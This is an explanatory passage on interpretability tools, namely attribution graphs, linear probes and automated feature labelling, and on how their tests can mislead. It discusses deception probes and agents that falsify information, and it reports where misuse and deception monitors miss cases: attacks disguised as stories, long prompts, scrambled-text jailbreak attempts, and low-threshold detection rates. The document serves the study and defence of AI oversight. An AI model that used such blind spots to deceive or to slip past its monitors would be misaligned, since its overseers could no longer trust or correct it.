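After step 3, only multiplication by fixed numbers and addition lie between one latent's output and the next latent's input. The direct effect of latent s on latent t is then

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is how strongly s fires and w(s → t) is how much one unit of s adds to t's input, summed over all the direct routes between them. If s fires at 3.0 and w is 0.2, the effect is 0.6. If another latent contributes 0.9 and an error term −0.1, the total input to t is 1.4, apart from any fixed constant. These effects are the edges of an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the possible outputs. A graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it. The default settings of Ameisen and colleagues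 remove about nine in ten nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour.

A person can check all this arithmetic, and on this prompt the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model. But step 2 would produce this match for any transcoder. If a broken transcoder always predicted zero, the error terms would equal the full MLP outputs, and the match would still be perfect. The match is therefore no evidence that the latents reflect the model's own mechanism, and Ameisen and colleagues say that it doesn't guarantee this.

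### A perfect score for the wrong mechanism

Removing the error terms doesn't solve the problem, because a transcoder can predict every training output from the wrong input. Suppose an MLP receives two signals. The first is 1 when a message comes from the developer, and the second is 1 when the message opens the conversation. The MLP copies the first signal to its output, which makes the model obey the message. In the transcoder's training data, developer messages always open the conversation and no other messages do, so the signals always coincide. A transcoder with one latent that reads the second signal is then exactly right every time:

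| From developer | Opens conversation | MLP output | Transcoder output | In training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

The reconstruction error and the graph's error terms are all zero, and the code is as sparse as it would be with the right latent. The graph attributes the model's obedience to the message coming first. Switching off both signals doesn't expose the mistake, since both outputs fall to 0. The mistake shows only when one signal is changed without the other. More training data of the same kind wouldn't help either.

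*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that matching outputs can't distinguish two mechanisms that always give the same output in tests. Researchers sometimes still infer from matching outputs that the mechanism is right. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for the smallest Qwen-3 model matched 98.7% of its tokens, and concludes that a poor decomposition wasn't why a certain circuit was missing. But the toy transcoder matches 100% of the time on its training data, and its graph still omits the connection that matters.

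Olah shows that training can produce such mistakes even when the correct solution is available. His layer takes the absolute value of each entry in a list separately. He made about 5% of the training data a single repeated input, with 1 in the first three entries and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a latent that fired on that input and produced all three outputs. The sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for three, so it favours this solution, much as it favours a "French contract" latent in an autoencoder.

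Olah also tested a possible remedy: penalising differences between the Jacobians of the layer and the transcoder. A Jacobian is a table of how fast each output changes with each input. For a developer message that opens the conversation, the MLP's Jacobian is (1, 0) and the transcoder's is (0, 1), so the mistake is visible on an ordinary training example. In his toy model the penalty removed the memorised latent, although some other latents stayed slightly off. He doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where overlapping features blur the Jacobian. A transcoder can also lower the penalty artificially through latents that have large weights but barely fire.

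### Shortcuts across layers

An ordinary transcoder can stray only so far from the model's computation, because it has to predict the real MLP's output at every layer. Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom, and one benefit is shorter paths through the graph. On one analogy prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long, compared with 3.7 when each layer had a separate transcoder. But a shorter path may omit a step that the model really takes.

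*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this on a two-layer network with hand-set weights. The network takes four true-or-false inputs, a, b, c and d, and checks whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The first layer does the two comparisons, and the second combines their results. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. Its reconstruction was perfect, but it used no second-layer latents. Instead, eight first-layer latents acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. The actual network no longer gives the right answer when the link between its layers is cut.

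The sparsity penalty encourages this because it rises less when an active latent writes to another layer than when a second latent does. The penalty for each latent depends on the length of all its output vectors stacked together. A latent that writes with strength 1 to two layers has a stacked length of √2, or about 1.41, whereas two latents that each write with strength 1 to one layer have a total length of 2.

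A commenter on the work suggested a more convincing test, which is to try the transcoder on inputs other than plain true and false, since what matters is whether a circuit predicts behaviour on new inputs. The evidence from real models is also indirect, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2, the first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder contributed nearly all of the output. Both results would be expected if the transcoder skips steps.

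### Testing the edges

Since a graph might describe the wrong mechanism, researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test it by changing latents inside the original model. Ameisen and colleagues did this for Haiku's answer to 36 + 59. The graph had one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When they reversed the latents for "ends in 6", the model answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the tens digit but giving the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should give 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

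Some of these tests can hardly fail. With attention frozen, changing one latent and measuring the next mostly repeats the multiplication that produced the edge, so Ameisen and colleagues describe direct edges as "nearly forced" to be confirmed. The informative test is whether the change reaches later latents and the output. The researchers also usually changed groups of latents and reported the range of layers with the largest effect, which makes the tests easier to pass.

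Their broader tests gave mixed results. On 20 prompts, they switched off every latent in the graph and measured the change in later latents. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.72, where 1 is a perfect ordering. This measure compares the sizes of the effects but ignores whether they were increases or decreases. They then made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the shifts in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders reconstruct activations better but did slightly worse on the direction of the shifts and much worse on their size.

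Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested whether planning latents act through other latents. Their graphs for Qwen-3 models suggested that latents for a planned word such as "accountant" activate others that favour "an" over "a". Switching off the planning latents made the model worse at producing "an", and multiplying their activations by five helped a great deal on examples the model had got wrong. The effects were much weaker when the researchers held all other latents fixed, which is good evidence that the intermediate latents matter.

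Birardi and Paulo (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. They grouped latents automatically by concept and ran 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B without freezing attention. One task asked for the capital of the state containing a given city. They suppressed the latents for one state's city, name and capital and amplified those for another state, to see whether the answer switched. It switched for 72.8% of pairs, compared with 0.7% for random latents and 4.2% for the latents with the most influence in the graph. In a task about painters' first names, it switched for only 18.9%, compared with 1.1% for random latents.

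In these figures, a pair counts as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, after a search for a suitable strength. The controls had a similar search, so the comparison is fair, but 72.8% doesn't measure how often a prediction fixed in advance would succeed. Some combinations also amplify the latents for the answer itself. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the labels than for the route drawn between them.

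What a test can find depends largely on how researchers choose their interventions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a statistical procedure that samples interventions at random. It typically decides independently for each internal variable whether to swap in its value from another text. If each of the two coinciding signals has a 50% chance of being swapped, about half the tests will change just one of them. If the swapped-in values come from a text where both signals are absent, a few dozen tests would almost certainly catch the faulty transcoder. A real model has far more variables, and random swaps might rarely separate the two that matter.

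Interventions can also distort what they measure. Many tests of a circuit replace the signals from the rest of the model and check whether the output stays the same. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) explains how this can favour whichever of two equally large circuits is worse at reproducing the model's behaviour on new prompts. A circuit may score well because it happens to work with the replacement signals rather than because the model normally uses it.

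### Errors and frozen attention

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence passes through latents and how much comes from error terms. Completeness is the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes that doesn't come from error terms, with more weight given to nodes that matter more for the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. For one sentence from a patent document, Ameisen and colleagues got a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so error terms supplied 20% of the weighted inputs and 39% of the influence on the output. The second share is larger because errors enter at every step. If each of two steps is 80% explained, the whole path is 64% explained. With separate transcoders for each layer, the replacement score was 0.37. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for cross-layer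 transcoders, reports a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for the small models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

Neither score detects a wrong mechanism, and the faulty transcoder for developer messages would score 1 on both. A low score is more useful because it shows that much of the computation is missing. In one example, a user asked Haiku to write malware in scrambled text and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, which have no inputs in the graph, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. This gap is a problem because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text.

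Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it, and the scores don't measure this gap. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a latent marking the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. They found many cases like this, where the graph was "essentially useless". Their perturbation tests also kept attention frozen, so they don't test this part of the computation. The graphs also omit inactive latents by default, even though a model may give an answer because something has suppressed its "can't answer" latents.

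A graph that describes the mechanism incorrectly can still help detect errors. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) built graphs for the reasoning steps of a Llama model and trained a classifier to recognise faulty steps from properties such as the number of active latents and how densely they connect. Given one faulty and one correct arithmetic step, the classifier ranked the faulty one as more suspicious about 92% of the time, against 76% for the best rival method. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the figures were 70% and 63%. Catching 95% of the faulty steps there would also flag about 80% of the correct ones. The patterns that indicated an error differed between kinds of task, so such a classifier needs new evidence that it works for each new use.

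## Probes trained to detect a chosen property

The classifier for faulty reasoning steps took its evidence from a whole attribution graph. A probe does a similar job with much less machinery, because it turns an activation directly into a score. For a linear probe, the formula is:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of learned weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a learned constant. The product w·h is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts w·h + b to a number between 0 and 1. For a toy activation h = (2, 1, 0), with w = (1.5, −1, 0.5) and b = −1, the total w·h + b is 3 − 1 + 0 − 1 = 1, so p is about 0.73. The user chooses a threshold, and the probe flags every text that scores above it.

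To train a probe, a developer collects texts and labels each one 1 if it has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The developer then runs the target model on the texts, records the activations, and adjusts w and b to minimize the average loss. The loss for one text is −ln(p) if its label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) if its label is 0. Wrong answers therefore have a higher loss the more confident they are. In the toy example, the loss is 0.31 if the label is 1 and 1.31 if it is 0.

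A linear probe for Gemma-2-2B has 2,305 learned numbers, which would fit on a few printed pages. The formula guarantees that only the activation's position along the direction w affects the score. The calculation is also highly repeatable. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested probes under changes in batch size and numerical precision, which alter activations very slightly. When the probes read the prompt, fewer than one verdict in a thousand flipped. While the model was writing, the same changes sometimes led it to choose a different word, which caused nearly all the changed verdicts. But nobody could tell from the 2,305 numbers alone which property a probe detects, such as lying or sentence length.

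### What the labels teach a probe

Training finds a direction that separates the two groups of examples, whether or not it reflects the difference the developer had in mind. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 datasets, including one for distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT's. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, and the probes read only the last token. When the researchers ran an ordinary probe from this task over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The test texts had the same quirk as the training texts, so the test score did not reveal the problem.

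The labels can also be wrong. Another of the datasets, CoLA, marks English sentences as grammatical or not. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 of its sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label on 25% of them. An earlier check with native speakers had found 13% disagreement. The models' votes can be wrong too, but many of the disputed sentences really were ungrammatical.

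Some probes are built from very few examples. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) derived its probe's direction from 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair set the same task, once as if in real use and once as if in a test. Any other consistent difference between the two framings, such as more formal wording in one, would also become part of that direction.

Testing a probe on a new subject doesn't necessarily reveal that it learned a shortcut. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. However, the lies in all three subjects came from the same prompt template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to detect the template.

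### Control tasks

A flexible probe can also do well by memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe could recognise the word and recall its label.

Their control task gives every word a random label from the same set of 45 and keeps it wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might always be 12 and "run" always 31. There is no grammar behind these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

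| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on the real task. The large network predicts random labels nearly as well, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar in an accessible form. The linear probe provides better evidence, although it also memorised a good deal.

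*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe. Its own method looked the least selective by this measure, but its other experiments suggested the opposite. The control task's random labels depend on the word, so activations that make the word easy to identify should also help with that task. This objection fits Hewitt and Liang's results, in which linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on the second but less selective, perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

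A larger problem for oversight is that probes can use shortcuts other than memorisation. The punctuation probe would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it would have high selectivity. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far when it takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the target property, because high selectivity shows only that they encode something that coincides with the labels.

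Researchers who suspect that a probe relies on a particular shortcut can design a control for it. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation copied from a written-out chain of reasoning will help the model reach the right answer directly. Activations from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful clue. The paper scores probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other.

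### Ordinary probes against autoencoder-based ones

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could help probes avoid these shortcuts. They used a form of sparse probing, in which a linear probe reads only the autoencoder latents (16 or 128 in most tests) that differ most between the two groups. If latents correspond to concepts, such a probe should need fewer examples and be easier to inspect.

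Researchers compared an autoencoder-based probe with five ordinary methods that read the activation directly. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best score on validation data, as a researcher with all the methods available would, and then measured it on separate test data. With plenty of training data, the autoencoder-based probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including it among the options slightly lowered the average test score. It also gave no overall advantage when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were partly random.

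It also tended to do worse when the texts changed. One latent identified the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored 0.64 on French translations because it didn't fire on the French phrase.

One earlier result in favour of autoencoders may have come from a weak comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues found that autoencoder-based probes using every token outperformed ordinary probes using only the last token on 19.6% of datasets. This fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes had a good way to combine tokens, and was 2.2% when both kinds used only the last token.

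A single autoencoder latent was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe on the CoLA sentences whose labels the language models had rejected. This is probably because one latent has much less capacity to fit mistakes in its training labels, which is a good reason to use latents for auditing a dataset. For detecting a known property with decent labels, the ordinary probe is usually the better choice, and it doesn't depend on a second trained network.

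### Production probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account of probes in commercial use. The team at Google DeepMind wanted to use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Cybersecurity experts labelled short attack prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them, such as questions about how a past breach happened. Every test set differed in some way from the training data. In one, the researchers hid attack requests in very long prompts full of ordinary code.

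The simplest design scores every token with a linear probe and takes the average. Suppose that 20 tokens of an attack each score 10, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1.2, and the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is very close to −1, so the same attack passes. Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution, but it gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to produce a high score by accident. As a compromise, the team selected for further tests a design that takes a weighted average over each stretch of 10 tokens and reports the highest.

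| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 47.56% |
| Highest token score, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.52% |
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 20.65% |

In the last column, Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten each attack as part of a story. The selected probe missed 42.46% of these attacks, yet its overall test error was only 2.64%. The overall error weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That weighting is sensible for a product with millions of harmless users, but anyone who saw only the overall error would badly overestimate the probe's resistance to attackers.

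The team also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the ones that score well. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, and the final one performed about as well as the best human designs. But that design contained complicated gating, and late in the search the best programs had comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". This is a drawback if overseers value probes because people can read them. By contrast, a project called GAVEL uses rules that a person can check. According to SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals*, it trains narrow detectors for elements such as "create content" and "personal information", then combines them with written logical rules to detect threats like phishing. Each detector still depends on its labels.

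### How far a test score reaches

Deception probes show the same sensitivity to new data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained five probes on pairs of conversations with identical answers, where only the system prompt determined whether the answer was honest or deceptive. On similar data, three of the five had a perfect AUROC of 1.000. On a new dataset that also defined deception through the context, four stayed above 0.95. On a role-play dataset, where the answers themselves were deceptive, the best probe reached 0.706. Another team's probe had scored 0.964 on that role-play data with a much larger model, and the paper suggests that model size may explain the gap.

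Part of this weakness comes from narrow training data. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that deception probes failed when the writing style changed. Adding varied styles to the training data raised the average AUROC to about 0.98, even on styles the probes had not seen. Some probes generalize without this added variety. *Legible Failures* (2026) reports on a probe that detects when a model mixes up which details belong to which entity. Without retraining, the probe still detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did on all six models tested when the vocabulary, filler text or amount of distracting material changed. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), however, a standard probe trained on competition mathematics scored only 0.63 on school word problems, even though the target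 model was the same.

Probes also need retesting when developers replace the target model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) finds that probes can keep working on a successor trained from the original model. It also recommends comparing every new probe with a classifier given only the text, using prompts whose wording doesn't reveal the label. If the text classifier does equally well, the probe has added no evidence from inside the model.

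All these results, good and bad, came from assembling labelled cases and counting the errors. The best argument for probes is that they can be tested this simply. Interpreting a sparse autoencoder means accepting tens of thousands of implicit claims about what its latents mean, and interpreting an attribution graph means accepting a claim for every edge, whereas using a probe means accepting one claim that can be tested directly against a labelled dataset. But the error rate applies only to cases like those in the dataset. Kumar could repair a style-related failure because somebody had thought of testing styles. An overseer who doesn't know how the next dangerous case will differ can't collect examples of it in advance.

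### Rare cases and false alarms

Even if a probe's low error rate holds on new data, most of its alerts can be false when the target is rare. Suppose an overseer runs a probe over a million transcripts, of which 100 are bad. The probe detects 99% of the bad ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. It correctly flags 99 transcripts but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct.

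The score p overstates the probability that a transcript is bad when bad transcripts are rarer in use than in the training data. If the training data had equal numbers of good and bad transcripts, a well-calibrated score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that a transcript is bad in a population with that same balance. With one bad transcript for every 9,999 harmless ones, the odds become 99 to 9,999, or a probability of about 1%. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

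AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the target is or where the user sets the threshold, so a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many bad transcripts when the threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for AI agents that falsify information and found an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the bad transcripts, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. These false-alarm rates are per turn, so a longer transcript has more chances to trigger a false alarm. If the errors were independent, a harmless transcript of ten turns would trigger one nearly 10% of the time at the 1% setting.

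Developers deal with false alarms by adding a second check. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a probe that screens all of Claude's traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. According to United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*, the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the complete system refuses only 0.05% of production traffic. Kramár and colleagues found that passing about 8% of prompts from their probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone, though the error bars were wide.

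A low-compute probe is very useful as a first filter, since many false alarms are acceptable if a second check sorts them. But that second check must be trusted too, and in these systems it is another trained model. It also can't catch a harmful transcript that the probe scored as clearly harmless. In earlier work on low-compute monitors, Anthropic warned that developers should let attackers adapt to a detector before relying on its test results.

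### Labelling deception

The review *AI safety at the frontier* points out that both companies built their probes to catch people misusing a model, and neither addressed a model that is itself misbehaving. Deception by a model is harder to label than misuse. An expert can read a prompt and say whether it asks for an attack, but deception depends on what the model believes and is trying to achieve, which the transcript may not reveal.

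Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider this the main obstacle to progress. They focus on strategic deception, where a system tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. Researchers can easily train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, but the model may just be reacting to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything. To tell whether the model is being strategically deceptive, researchers have to vary the situation and see whether its behaviour depends on what the listener is likely to believe.

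Role-play is another reason to doubt the labels. One benchmark tells the model that it is a secret service agent who must answer the President's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false reassurance that the benchmark was designed to elicit, but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's posture and facial expression, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. An author who writes a lying character isn't lying to the reader, so a probe that doesn't flag this transcript as deceptive might be right.

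A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept identifying itself as Qwen even under questioning. A researcher who knows the model is Gemini would label this a lie. Smith and colleagues think the prompt more likely changed the model's belief about its identity, in which case the answer was honest.

Smith and colleagues examine several ways around these difficulties. Building a detector of known falsehoods would not require establishing intent, but it would still require knowing what the model believes. Researchers could train a chosen belief into a model, but they would then have to check that the model really holds it. Labels taken from the model's written reasoning work when the model states its plan to deceive, but they count every unstated deception as honest. A probe that matches these labels may detect only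 talk about deceiving. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents that act in realistic settings, because an action can contradict what the agent claims. *AgentDecept* is a step in that direction, although its probe reads the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processes transcripts from another, Gemini. The probe can therefore detect signs of falsification in a transcript, but it has no access to Gemini's beliefs.

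Even with correct labels, a probe might not work. A chess program may often attack by moving one piece out of another's way without having any internal component for that tactic, because it finds each such move through general search. If deception arises this way in language models, there may be no common direction for a probe to find. It is also possible that a probe trained on simple, instructed lies would detect strategic ones well. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but without confidently labelled cases of strategic deception, nobody can measure how often such a probe would miss it, even if the target model has not learned to avoid detection.

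## Language models that label features

To build a probe, a developer first chooses a property and collects labelled examples of it. Training a sparse autoencoder or transcoder instead produces tens of thousands of latents, and someone then has to work out what each one responds to. This is too much work to do by hand, so researchers usually have language models write and grade the labels.

### From example texts to a score

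The procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers run the target model and the autoencoder on a large collection of text and record how strongly each latent fires on each token.
2. For one latent, they pick texts that activate it, often the ones that activate it most strongly, and mark the tokens where it fires. A language model called the explainer reads these texts and writes a label, such as "units of measurement".
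3. A language model called the judge receives the label and some new texts, but not the activations, and predicts where the latent fires.
4. A program compares the predictions with the recorded activations and calculates a score.

Bills and colleagues (2023) introduced this procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applying it to individual neurons. Their judge estimated the activation at every token, and the score was the correlation between the estimated and real activations. This method, called simulation, takes a lot of compute, so researchers now often ask the judge yes-or-no questions instead. In detection, the judge predicts whether a text activates the latent anywhere. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the latent activates on specific tokens marked in the text.

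*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines SAEBench's score as the share of texts for which the judge predicts correctly. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a similar score for a model designed to have interpretable neurons. GPT-4o-mini labelled 100 random neurons based on their top-activating texts, then classified 20 new texts for each neuron, 10 that activated it and 10 that didn't. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same validation loss and 50% for guessing.

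The judge can test a label without knowing how the explainer arrived at it, and an overseer who distrusts the judge can read the 20 test texts and make the predictions themselves. But an untrusted explainer could still write a label that holds for the test texts and fails elsewhere, and an honest one can do so by accident.

### A label that fits only the strongest activations

Suppose a latent fires 1,000 times in a collection of text. The strongest 100 activations are all on weights, as in "2000 kg of steel". The other 900 are a tenth as strong. Of these, 150 are on weights and 750 are on lengths of time, as in "10 days". The explainer reads some of the strongest examples and writes "units of weight". To keep the example simple, suppose the judge applies this label perfectly and no silent text mentions a weight. With equal numbers of active and silent texts, the expected score depends on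 how researchers choose the active ones:

| Choice of active texts | Active texts that fit the label | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the strongest 100 | 100% | 100% |
| In proportion to activation strength | 61% | 80% |
| Every activation equally likely | 25% | 63% |

The label scores perfectly on the first test, although it misses three quarters of the activations. *Sparse Transformer* chooses active texts in the second way. An overseer who relied on the label would take a weak activation as a sign that the text mentions a weight, and would be wrong five times out of six.

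Weak activations of real latents also tend to differ from strong ones. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) gave a language model five texts that activated the same latent, four from the strongest tenth of its activations and one from the weakest tenth. The model picked out the weak one 51% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

Balanced tests also hide the kind of false alarms that probes produce when their targets are rare. If a latent fires on only one text in a thousand, a label can score 95% on a balanced test even though most of the ordinary texts that fit the label don't activate the latent.

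### Labels for models that have learned nothing

A label can also be accurate when the target model has learned nothing. Korznikov and colleagues got nearly normal label scores from some partly random autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025; ICLR 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained the autoencoders normally and randomised the language model instead.

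They used the Pythia family of language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared the trained version of each with four others:

- Fully re-randomised: random numbers replace all the weights, with the same mean and variance as each of the trained weight matrices.
- Re-randomised except for embeddings: the model keeps the trained vectors that represent tokens at its input and output, and everything in between is random.
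- Step 0: the model has the weights it started with before any training.
- Noise control: the model is trained, but fresh random noise replaces the input vector of every token, so a word has a different vector each time it occurs.

For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 random latents and judged the labels by fuzzing, scored by AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped across layers, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Heap and colleagues also published scores for a few randomly chosen latents from this model. Across ten latents per version from the first half of the model, the average score is 0.92 for the trained version, 0.83 for the random version that kept its embeddings and 0.51 for the noise control. Ten latents are too few to measure the gap between the first two, but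 both are clearly far above the control.

The effect depends on the model and the data. Random versions of the smallest Pythia model scored relatively low, and the gap between random and trained versions narrowed as the models grew. An earlier study of one-layer language models found that label scores separated trained models from random ones well. Another study found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may be different because words are already rare and meaningful before any model processes them.

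A random network still responds consistently to each word, so an autoencoder can learn a latent that fires on "record" or "tasks", which is easy to label. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, and some latents that fired on many different words still matched their labels. In random models, latents tended to fire on one or a few tokens in every layer.

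Some of the published labels are also worse than their scores suggest. One latent from a random model fires on the word "hand", and three of its five examples contain the phrase "on the other hand". Its label describes body parts and objects held in the hand, but the label scored 0.917, presumably because the judge only had to look for the word. Another latent's examples all contain the letters "unted", as in "undaunted" and "headhunted". Its label describes a response to the token "ol" but scored 0.926, perhaps because the label also mentions word endings, which was enough of a clue for the judge.

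These results show that a high average label score isn't enough to establish that an autoencoder has found something the target model learned. Many labels do predict activations well, even in random models. The results don't show that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models, and Heap and colleagues explicitly make no such claim. A latent for "record" could even be called a faithful reading of a random network, because keeping words distinct is nearly all that such a network does. The practical lesson is to run the same pipeline on a random version of the target model and see how much of the score remains.

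### What happens when the test is repeated

So far, we have taken each score at face value. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether a latent keeps its score when researchers change something that shouldn't matter much. They used autoencoders for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, another open language model, and changed one of four things at a time:

- the collection of text;
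- the random draw of activating examples from it;
- the language model that writes the label;
- the wording of the label, without changing its meaning.

They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. It is 1 if every latent keeps its score, and about 0 if a latent's score in one run doesn't help to predict its score in the next. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.75 are good. Each cell in this table gives the result for Pythia-160M, then for Apertus-8B:

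| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

The results for the random draw are the most worrying because there is no reason to prefer one draw to another. A new collection of text is a less clear test, since a latent may really respond to only one kind of writing. But scores were also unstable between two general collections of web text, where this explanation is less convincing.

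Average scores are much steadier than the scores of individual latents. The mean detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections, which fits Chanin's finding that SAEBench's average interpretability score barely changes when the test is rerun. But on simulation and detection, the ten best latents from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance, or less. An overseer who picked latents for a monitor by their label scores would therefore pick a largely different set after a new draw. Comparing the labels wouldn't reveal this instability, because the labels stayed similar even when their scores changed.

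Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three autoencoder architectures. For every score and both models, the four pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variance than architecture did. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% and architecture for less than 7%. However, this compares four sources of variance with one, and architecture's small share could also mean that the three designs are about equally interpretable. Either way, a small difference between scores in two papers is weak evidence that one autoencoder is better.

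The study used only one judge, and each text collection contained only 10,000 passages of 32 tokens. Testing each latent on more texts would presumably make individual scores steadier. The researchers recommend repeating the test on several random draws and reporting how well the results agree.

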